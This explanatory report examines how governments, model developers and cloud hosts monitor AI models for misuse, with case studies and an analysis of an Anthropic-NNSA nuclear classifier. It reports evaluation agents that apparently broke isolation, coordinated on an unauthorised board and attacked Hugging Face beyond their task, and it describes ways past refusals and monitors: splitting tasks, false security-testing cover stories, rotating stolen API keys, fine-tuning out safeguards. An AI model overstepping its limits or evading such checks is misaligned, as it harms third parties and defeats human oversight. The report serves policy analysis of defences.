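# Are governments doing enough to watch powerful AI models for misuse, and whose responsibility is it?

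## What watching for misuse involves and who can see what

Watching for misuse means noticing the few people who want an AI model's help with a break-in, a fraud or a weapon, when most want help with software, documents or homework. The companies that build the models do much of this, because the requests usually pass through their computers. Cloud firms do some, and governments test models, gather reports and enforce the criminal law. Whether governments do enough, and who should do the rest, depends a good deal on what each party can see.

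Misuse here means a person or group deliberately using an AI model to cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or developing a weapon. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, also covers deliberate harm and leaves out accidents. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser, sometimes act outside their instructions. Telling an agent to break into a company is misuse. If the agent was given a harmless software test and broke into a company along the way, that is not misuse, and the fault lies with whoever should have controlled the agent. Both problems may show up in the same logs, but banning the customer only helps against misuse.

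A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Users can reach a closed model only through the servers of its developer or a partner. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the weights of an open-weight model (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves).

### Four kinds of watching

Pre-release testing measures what a model can do, and how well its safeguards hold, before the public can use it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that a developer places around a model. Testing can show that a model writes working attack code, or that a reworded request gets past its refusals, while the developer still has time to delay or narrow the release. It cannot identify people misusing the model, because the model has no outside users yet. According to NIST, the results also carry over poorly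 to real-world use, because testers may lack a real attacker's time, infrastructure or niche expertise, and some realistic trials would be dangerous or unethical to run. Tests can also overstate the danger, as when an inexpensive early benchmark points to a dangerous ability that stricter trials do not confirm.

Another difficulty is that a model's abilities can grow after testing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such growth "non-model gains". A user can let the model spend more computation on each answer, connect it to tools and other copies of itself, or give it restricted data that the testers never had. In one case they cite, a technique for spending more computation raised Qwen3-4B, a small model, to the level of larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They concede that many of the striking demonstrations still used models at or near the frontier,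 so testing the base model remains informative. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a developer has some interest in concluding that developers' tests aren't enough on their own, but the mechanism they describe seems sound.

Use monitoring means examining prompts, outputs and account behaviour while a model is in service. It is the activity most likely to catch someone attempting misuse. NIST recommends doing it in tiers, with lightweight automated scans across the traffic and human review of what they flag. Intent is hard to judge from text, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its guide for customers who build on its models, warns that the system may flag legitimate security research. A determined user can also spread requests over many accounts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists this tactic among the threats to any monitoring scheme. Monitoring also cannot cover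 traffic that never reaches a provider's server.

An incident report is a notice from a company to an authority that serious harm, or a near miss, has occurred. In its draft, NIST asks for verified cases to be shared more widely, with incident databases and other developers, in a standard format. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on an earlier draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and wanted companies to report some information directly to government as well. Reports can reveal what tests and filters missed, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong, and they depend on somebody knowing that an AI model played a part.

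The remaining activity is tracking which models exist and who runs them. It's hard to say which models belong on the list. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models that met the size criterion in the US definition of a "dual-use foundation model", and thought that few of them, if any, posed a serious risk. Lawmakers have mostly sorted models by the computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari points out that neither threshold counts the computation used on a model after training.

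Tracking also has a gap before models are released. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, describes models being used inside a company for months while policymakers have no way to follow what they can do. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that companies often run these internal versions with reduced safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. A malicious employee would be well placed to exploit one. A government with a complete register of models would know where to look, but it couldn't tell from the register what people were asking the models to do.

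### What "governments training models to watch" can mean

The proposal that governments should train models to watch for misuse can mean three quite different things.

A government can help a company build a classifier, an AI system that labels content as harmful or benign, by supplying knowledge the company lacks. NIST notes that information about chemical and biological weapons is often closely guarded, and Goemans and colleagues list nuclear physics and undisclosed software vulnerabilities among the information that a developer's own testers may never see. The company still trains and runs the classifier, and officials need not read any prompts.

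A government could instead run its own detection model, but somebody would have to send it the prompts. That makes access and privacy at least as hard a problem as training the model.

A government could also train its own frontier model. It would see how people used that model and gain staff who understood such systems first-hand, but it would have no more access to private companies' traffic than before.

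The rest of this report refers to these three as "supplying knowledge", "a government detector" and "a national model". They differ in cost and in what they let a government see, so an argument for one may not support the others.

### Who sees what

The table shows the usual arrangement for a closed model. An application builder is a firm that builds its own product, such as a coding assistant, on someone else's model.

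| | Prompts | Account identity | Model weights | Computing use | Real-world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | On its own service, unless the customer has an exemption; through a cloud host, only if the terms allow it | The paying account; the end user at most as a code | Yes | On its own service | Only if someone reports it |
| Cloud host | For models it serves, to an extent that varies by model and contract | The paying customer | Holds the copy it serves | Yes, by customer | Only if someone reports it |
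| Application builder | Its own users' prompts, if it keeps them | Its own users' logins, if it requires them | No | Its own consumption | Only if someone reports it |
| Government | Only what companies hand over, by choice or under legal order | The same | Not routinely | Some training totals, little about use | Through police, agencies and victims |
| Victim | No | No | No | No | Yes, though often not its cause |

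The technical means for the company rows already exist. Ansari reviewed the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) and found that all four count the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) in each request and tie requests to an authenticated account. Authenticating an account does not verify the person using it, and Ansari distinguishes this from the full "know your customer" checks that banks perform.

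Whether a developer can see the prompts sent to its models depends on the route a request takes. On its own service, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, according to Ansari, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Many businesses reach the same models through a cloud host. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models from its own Azure cloud and does not make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. Microsoft's reviewers can open only material that the monitoring system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. Approved customers can turn off this storage and human review, though automated checks may continue.

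Such terms can change quickly, as they did for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On Bedrock, the AWS service for running other companies' models, AWS had usually copied a developer's software into accounts the developer could not enter, so the developer saw no prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 customers instead had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS now labels that sharing mode "legacy". Under the current terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, its staff may review what a classifier flags, and Anthropic receives none of the traffic. Some enterprise customers are exempt from storage until the end of 2026.

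As of August 2026, Google Cloud's terms still required customers to share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic. If two firms sent the model the same prompt, one through Google Cloud and the other through a cloud without this requirement, Anthropic could read only the first firm's prompt. For most other models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious, and customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

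All of this comes from the companies' descriptions of their own practices, which go out of date quickly. Ansari, working from documents saved in May, lists the storage period for Google's stricter tier as 60 days. By August, Google listed it as 30 days.

### An intruder on a closed model

Suppose a user named Colin wants to get into a former employer's payroll system. He uses a coding assistant that a small software firm built on one of OpenAI's closed models. He asks which weaknesses affect the payroll software, and then for code to exploit one.

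The software firm has Colin's email address and, if it keeps logs, the whole conversation, though it may well have nobody who reads them. OpenAI receives the text and knows the firm's account, but it doesn't know who Colin is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that builders attach an optional "safety identifier" to each user's requests, and that they first hash the email address, or scramble it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. Some builders send requests through an intermediary, such as the gateway in Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, which can pass a similar code to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta without naming the person.

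If OpenAI's systems detect the exploit request and suspicious activity on the account passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend access to its models with the strongest cyber capabilities. If the firm has supplied identifiers, OpenAI can cut off Colin alone, after human review and warnings. If it hasn't, OpenAI may cut off the whole firm, including customers who were only fixing web pages. Either way, OpenAI doesn't learn Colin's name unless the firm provides it.

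OpenAI also can't easily tell whether Colin is a criminal, because a security tester hired by the employer to probe its payroll system might type the same words. The employer knows whom it has hired, but it never sees the prompt.

The government doesn't know about any of this because no one has reported it. If Colin gets in, the employer will find an odd login and some missing records, but no sign that a model helped. Police could trace the attack from there, since the software firm's records may link the code to an email address. But if the employer takes six weeks to notice, OpenAI may have deleted its logs, which it keeps for 30 days.

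### The same intruder on an open-weight model

If Colin instead downloads an open-weight model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, and runs it on his own computer, the software firm is no longer involved. The developer still has the weights, as does everyone else, but sees no prompts, account or computing use. Hugging Face may have a record that somebody downloaded a popular file. If the model refuses his request, Colin can retrain it, and Ansari finds that such fine-tuning can remove the safeguards built into the model. The developer can do little about it afterwards, since NIST warns that the options for withdrawing a model are "severely limited" once its weights are widely available.

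If a user's computer is too small to run the model, he can rent hardware from a cloud firm, which can then see who is paying and how hard the chips are working. The firm can't readily see what the model is writing. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring content on rented hardware might have to wait for advances in confidential computing, which processes data without exposing it. They also consider watching for unusual bursts of computation, but doubt that a search for software weaknesses would stand out from a cloud firm's ordinary business.

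Colin could instead use an open-weight model that a cloud company runs for him, and the company could then inspect his prompts if it chose to. AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but that rule excludes the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

The employer sees the same odd login as before, but tracing it to a model is harder now because copies circulate widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) observes that the channels range from Hugging Face to dark-web forums. It describes a partial remedy in which developers embed a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in the model's weights. Investigators could use the watermark to learn where a copy came from, but they would probably need to obtain the copy first, and would presumably have found Colin by then.

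## How developers watch the use of their own models

A developer that can read the prompts sent to its model still has to find the few that matter, work out who sent them and decide what to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes the team that does this for its Claude models and lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. For its Gemini models, Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and closing malicious accounts.

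### From a flagged message to a banned account

Monitoring usually begins with a classifier, which scores a message or a whole conversation for likely harm. A high score can block the answer immediately or flag the conversation for later review. Anthropic also runs probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it works on a request. After studying accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic extended those probes to cover the behaviour it had seen in its riskiest users. This screening uses computation on every message it covers, and most of those messages are harmless.

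Scoring fails when a harmful project looks like ordinary work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes one example. People whom the company tied to Iranian security agencies used Claude to build, among other things, a browser extension that was presented as a prayer-times utility but harvested identities. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but the safeguards let through many requests for the surveillance software.

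Anthropic reviews flagged conversations a second time, several together, in a process it calls hierarchical summarisation. This helped when a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries, which Anthropic had built with US government experts, flagged conversations that, when reviewed together, were plainly just about news from the Middle East. The second review could also reveal misuse spread across requests that look innocent individually. It takes more computation, and a pattern may not appear until a user has returned several times.

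A developer also needs a way to link related requests. Anthropic traced a second group of accounts to one Chinese surveillance operation through shared infrastructure, but it can't do that with a competitor's logs. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case from Google's investigators in which a Chinese-linked espionage group used a switching tool to query Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator also used more than one AI model. Each developer sees only its own part of such an operation, and that part may look harmless.

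Next an analyst reads the material and compares it with what is visible elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes an influence operation in which OpenAI matched a batch of comments from a single ChatGPT account to posts by six different accounts on X. Some cases start without the classifier, because Anthropic also takes leads from intelligence partners and public sources. This step requires skilled labour and some loss of privacy, since an employee may read an innocent customer's conversations.

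Analysts often can't say for certain who is behind an account. Anthropic had only "medium confidence" that a government contractor ran the Chinese surveillance operation. Users sometimes reveal who they are, as in another case where one of the people compiling dossiers on religious leaders disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

Stolen access makes this much harder. Programs reach a paid model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and the developer records every request made with the key under its owner's account. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist attacking European political parties and media collected keys that other customers had left exposed and rotated among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own traffic. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The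 s1ngularity malware of August 2025 also used other people's access. According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), it looked for AI coding tools already installed on infected machines and used them to search for passwords and other secrets. If Colin, the intruder imagined earlier, had used a stolen key, OpenAI would have recorded his requests under the account of whoever lost it.

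Closing an account does the developer little harm, but a customer whose key was stolen, or who was doing legitimate security work, may lose a working product overnight. A ban also can't undo finished work. Anthropic found that one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, had used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform that covered roughly 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on local machines with local models, so the ban interrupted further design work but did not affect the deployed system.

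The developer can then tell others. After banning accounts that it linked to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic contacted government authorities, industry partners and victims. It generally promises to share information "where appropriate", and it decides what that means except where the law requires a report. Sharing takes investigators' time, and a detailed public account can show attackers how earlier ones were detected. But if the developer tells nobody, the banned user can switch to another company's model and continue.

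### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-known case of a developer catching serious misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it observes abusing AI). Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

A group that Anthropic believed to have Chinese state backing used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations worldwide, and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attempt, according to MSSP Alert's trade-press article *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*.

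Anthropic said it had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defences, and had split the attack into small technical tasks that each revealed little about its purpose. By Anthropic's account, this got them past Claude's refusals for a while, until the sustained activity triggered detection. Investigators then spent about ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

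The investigation lasted ten days, but the campaign may have lasted longer. Anthropic gave no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group had been using Claude before the company detected it. The bans evidently came too late for the few organisations the group had breached. Still, monitoring the pattern of use over time caught a careful, well-resourced user whom the model's refusals had failed to stop.

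Security researchers complained that they couldn't check any of this. A threat report normally includes indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that an attacker left behind, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Anthropic's report had none, so a company that feared it was among the 30 targets couldn't use the report to check. Anthropic also had to correct its description of the attack's speed, from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, and only Anthropic had the logs that could show which figure was right.

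The complaint seems fair, though indicators would have answered only part of it. Outsiders could have used them to confirm that someone attacked a given network from a given address, but not that an AI model did 80% to 90% of the work. That estimate depends on Claude's conversation records, so an outsider would need access to those records or trust in someone who had it.

Anthropic's September 2026 report is better in this respect, with indicators for many of its cases, including internet addresses, malware names and the identifiers of Telegram groups. One case also has some outside support. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to deliver malware to guests, and Microsoft had published its own account of that method in July. The two companies were probably looking at the same operation, with Anthropic seeing the prompts and Microsoft the effects.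 Anthropic's account is still the only evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

### What the companies reported in 2026

Anthropic has reported on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse and conventional weapons. A Russian group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until the products no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates in Changsha targeted roughly fifty organisations and kept an automated search for software flaws running while its members were away. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

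Anthropic is fairly open about some of its failures. When Chinese security officials used Claude to monitor dissidents, the safeguards "did not perform uniformly". In one instance Claude refused at first but complied after further prompting, and in another it complied over many sessions without being stopped.

Anthropic also reports that it found only one case of misuse of its Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards against cyberattacks. The case was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers. The safeguards may be working, or people who misuse those models may be better at hiding it. A count of detected cases can't show which explanation is right.

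Numbers of accounts are patchier. Anthropic reports 16 accounts for the Iranian operation but mentions only "accounts" in many other cases. It also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 16 a week. Automated safeguards and human investigators had together found these accounts. A rise in that number could mean more misuse or better detection, and telling whether 832 is most of the total or a small part of it would require an estimate of undetected misuse.

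Most of the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) involve deception. Its table of contents lists romance scams, two other scam operations, one case of "virtual targeting" and four covert influence operations. None of the headings refers to a computer intrusion or a weapon. OpenAI banned accounts in these cases, which also included fake legal services and a state-linked harassment effort. The case studies are a selection, so the difference from Anthropic's list may reflect what each company chose to publish more than who uses which model.

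Google has an advantage here because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. In one Mandiant case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker worked from inside a victim's cloud account, so the traffic came from legitimate addresses. A model developer without such a business would probably have learnt about the victims much later, if at all.

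Google's investigators also caught a Chinese-linked group using Gemini to design an automated framework for breaking into systems. They disabled the group's assets while it was still trying to build the framework. In another case, Google found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. Google believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, and that discovering it may have prevented a wide-scale attack.

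As of September, Google had not seen anyone deploy a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. That may be out of date, because the next edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dated 16 November, is subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

Microsoft's annual report covers July 2025 to June 2026 and is broader than the others. According to Help Net Security, it describes Chinese state groups that used AI to look for software flaws, Russian ones that used AI-generated tools, and North Koreans who used AI to invent personas and get hired as remote IT workers. Microsoft expects China, Russia, North Korea and Iran to keep adding AI to their intrusions. These findings cover attackers in general, whichever model they used. Microsoft's (2026) ten main takeaways from the report don't include a count of accounts closed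 for misusing AI.

Governments and the public learn a good deal from these reports about how people misuse AI, but not much about how well developers watch for misuse. To judge that, they would want the dates of the first harmful request and the first alarm in each case, and the number of innocent users the same system flagged. The few durations Anthropic gives aren't reassuring. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key to run attacks for about three weeks, and the hacktivist was active for a month. In both cases the keys' owners could also have noticed but didn't, or at least not quickly.

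### The cost of reading everything

Developers could catch more misuse by using more capable models to monitor traffic. A comparison published in 2025 found that general-purpose models instructed to judge whether a request was harmful detected misuse better than small filters designed for the job. Developers know that spending more computation on monitoring works, but they disagree with advocates of stronger monitors about whether it is worth the cost.

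Having a model check every one of its own conversations roughly doubles the computing cost of a service. That estimate is probably high where answers are long, because models usually need less computing to read text than to write it. The total cost is large across a very large service, although advocates point out that a single check costs very little. Having a smaller model from the same family do the checking would cost less. Proponents of this approach guessed that it would add about 10%, but they hadn't run the experiment.

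Stronger monitors may also flag too many harmless requests. General-purpose models tend to produce far-fetched explanations of how a request might cause some small harm, and the harmless prompts in the 2025 comparison may have been too obviously harmless to reveal this problem. If the monitor blocks answers, users will notice even a 1% error rate. False alarms seem to be a stronger objection to blocking than to monitoring after the fact, where they require a second look but the user need never know about them.

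Developers can avoid most of the expense by using the strong model selectively. Suppose a small filter checks all traffic and passes 2% of it to a monitor that costs as much to run as the model it watches. The second check adds about 2% to the computing bill instead of 100%. But the strong monitor never checks the requests that the filter misses, so if the filter catches 60% of harmful requests, the combination can catch at most 60%.

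Random sampling avoids that problem and works surprisingly well against long campaigns. Suppose the strong monitor reads a random 1% of requests and recognises half of the harmful ones it reads. Each harmful request then has a 0.5% chance of raising an alarm. An intruder who sends 1,000 of them has a chance of 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%, of escaping notice, but someone who asks a single harmful question about a pathogen has a 99.5% chance.

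If the intruder disguises the attack by splitting up the work, as GTG-1002 did, and the monitor recognises only one harmful request in twenty, the chance of escaping all 1,000 checks rises to about 61%. This figure understates the intruder's chances because it treats each request as an independent chance to catch them, while in practice a cover story that works once will often keep working.

Reading all traffic with the strongest available model therefore seems hard to justify for a general chatbot. It is easier to justify for particular models or customers where one missed request could be disastrous, because sampling is nearly useless for catching a single request. For espionage and large-scale fraud, a developer might gain more by linking accounts and reviewing their full histories than by scoring each message slightly more accurately.

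The companies disclose much less about what they now spend on monitoring. Anthropic's description of its Threat Intelligence team includes neither a headcount nor a budget. Microsoft (2026) reports the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers, but that figure covers the whole company and doesn't show how many look for people misusing AI. Without such numbers, a government can't easily tell whether a developer's monitoring has grown along with its customer base.

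### The Hugging Face delay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it, so this wasn't misuse in the sense used here, but it tested OpenAI's monitoring and shows how quickly a developer noticed serious harm from its own systems.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

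METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was better placed to notice this activity than misuse by customers. It didn't need to identify an anonymous user, and no cloud host or privacy agreement limited its access to its own evaluation.

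The test was harder than ordinary monitoring in another way, because staff expect to see hacking in a hacking evaluation. A classifier that looks for attack code would probably have flagged the permitted work along with the break-in. The difference was whether the targets were real, and a monitor that reads only text can have trouble determining that. OpenAI may well detect misuse by a suspicious customer faster, since customer traffic goes through systems designed to catch it. But a customer who claims to be running an authorised security test, as the GTG-1002 operators did, poses much the same problem.

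## Detection models built with government knowledge

Developers learn what fraud and hacking look like partly from the accounts they ban. That doesn't work well for nuclear weapons, because the relevant conversations are rare and much of the knowledge needed to recognize a dangerous one is secret. Anthropic therefore built its nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. The project, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, is a case of "supplying knowledge". Officials contributed expertise, while Anthropic kept control of the model and its users' conversations.

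### From secret testing to a working classifier

According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, NNSA specialists began in April 2024 by trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later had access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that ran until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the results.

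After about a year of this, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier that could score conversations in real time.

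The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic didn't want to show the NNSA its users' chats, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

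By the time of the announcement, the classifier was already scanning some of Claude's traffic as an experiment, but Anthropic didn't say what percentage. If it was 10%, for example, the classifier would have missed nine out of ten harmful conversations because it never scanned them.

The classifier caught some prompts from Anthropic's red team, the employees who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. They didn't know the classifier was running, so in that respect this was a better test than the synthetic one. But Anthropic didn't say how many prompts the classifier caught, and the employees were deliberately writing alarming ones.

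### What the test figures mean

In the synthetic test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described the remaining 5.2% as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful. They were harmful conversations that it had labelled benign, and the article was later corrected. A false-positive rate of 5.2% would mean 52,000 wrongly flagged conversations in every million innocent ones, so the error made the tool look far more intrusive than the test suggested. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave building nuclear reactors as an example of the conversations that the tool can block, although the classifier is supposed to allow ordinary discussion of nuclear energy.

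The figures also show roughly how many prompts of each kind Anthropic used. Let *h* be the harmful share of the test set. The classifier got 94.8% of those prompts right and all of the others, so

0.948*h* + (1 − *h*) = 0.962

which gives *h* = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. In a set of 300 prompts, about 219 would be harmful and 81 benign. The classifier would have missed eleven or twelve of the harmful ones.

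Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* when a test of *n* cases produces no errors. For 81 prompts, that is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 81.

At a rate of 3.7%, a million benign conversations would produce up to 37,000 flags. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, so this estimate applies to conversations about topics such as reactors, radiotherapy or arms control. Conversations about unrelated topics, such as spreadsheets, would probably be flagged far less often.

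Rare misuse makes the problem worse. Suppose that ten harmful conversations are hidden among that million benign ones. (The true number isn't public, and this one is only for illustration.) With a detection rate of 94.8%, the classifier catches nine or ten of them whatever its false-positive rate is. But the chance that any particular flag is real varies enormously:

| False-positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
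|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 1 in 2 |

So a classifier that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent users can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. For half of its flags to be correct, its false-positive rate has to be about as low as the rate of misuse. Anthropic would need to test about 300,000 benign prompts without an error to demonstrate a false-positive rate of 0.001% by the same method.

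An easier way to estimate the false-positive rate from real traffic is to measure the share of conversations that the classifier flags. When misuse is this rare, almost every flag is false, so the two figures are nearly the same. Anthropic should be able to calculate that share, but its announcement said only that the classifier "still performed well" on real conversations.

The 3.7% ceiling also depends on real conversations resembling the synthetic test prompts, and some didn't. The prompts apparently hadn't covered chats about Middle East news well, and such chats set off false alarms in use. The false-positive rate may therefore jump whenever nuclear weapons are in the news.

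False flags matter less if an automated check can clear most of them before a person looks. Anthropic's second review did this for the news chats. Suppose such a review clears 99% of false flags and keeps 95% of real ones. The 37,000 false flags would fall to 370, alongside about nine real cases. At five minutes each, an analyst could read them all in about 32 hours, compared with more than 3,000 hours without the review.

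The detection rate is uncertain too. The classifier missed about a dozen of some 220 harmful prompts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 97%. A bigger concern is that the harmful prompts came from the NNSA's examples and the classifier from its indicators, so the test mostly measures how well Anthropic taught the classifier the NNSA's idea of a dangerous conversation. It is weaker evidence that the classifier would catch a weapons-builder who asks in a way the NNSA didn't think of.

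### Does Claude know anything worth guarding?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier accomplishes much. According to AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a bomb both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal any and the classifier is unnecessary.

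Anthropic's announcement contains a partial answer, which is that the company was preparing for more capable models that might provide dangerous technical knowledge. A model also might not need secrets if it can piece together scattered public facts. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, describes this mechanism, although it considers an attacker looking for weak points in a nuclear facility and treats the danger as theoretical. Monitoring also has some value when Claude's answers are useless, because someone who keeps asking how to build a nuclear weapon is worth noticing.

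The dispute is difficult to settle from outside because Khlaaf's premise is about what Claude can reveal, which the NNSA spent a year investigating in secret. If its testers got nothing useful out of Claude, Khlaaf was right about the models of 2024 and 2025, and the classifier was a precaution for later ones. If they did get something useful, her premise was wrong.

The Forum's findings support her in another way. The experts it consulted thought that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge is a lesser one. The Forum therefore suggests that strengthening the physical and computer security of nuclear sites may make more sense than concentrating on what AI models can do. If that's right, even a perfect classifier would remove only a small part of the danger.

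Khlaaf's institute has also warned about giving AI companies any nuclear information. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that these companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse, and that outsiders may be able to extract sensitive data from a model trained on it. The argument is mainly about companies that want reactor-licensing data or work on weapons projects. It applies less to the NNSA's list, since the agency classified the information itself and handed over only what it had cleared, but it would be a serious objection to training a detector on the secrets themselves.

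Independent testing would help with some of this. The NNSA checked the results, but it had also helped build the classifier. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates for a different, unreleased system and that experts couldn't validate the company's claims. Anthropic did report a false-positive rate of zero for the nuclear classifier, but that figure is based on those eighty or so benign prompts.

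### Other developers and other weapons

Anthropic hoped its competitors would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, which it had founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That may be optimistic, because another developer would have to tune the classifier to its own traffic and would presumably want the NNSA to check the results again.

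It isn't clear that any other developer has adopted it. The Forum's January 2026 nuclear update doesn't mention the NNSA project, and refers to classifiers only as an option for flagging keywords. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page does list shared mitigation measures among the group's aims. A company could also have built something similar without announcing it.

OpenAI also has ties to the national laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported in January 2025 that about 15,000 scientists associated with the laboratories would get access to OpenAI's models. Some of the work concerned securing nuclear materials and weapons, and OpenAI researchers with security clearances were to review selected uses. The article doesn't mention using the scientists' knowledge to monitor the public's use of ChatGPT.

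The NNSA's continued involvement is uncertain even at Anthropic. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

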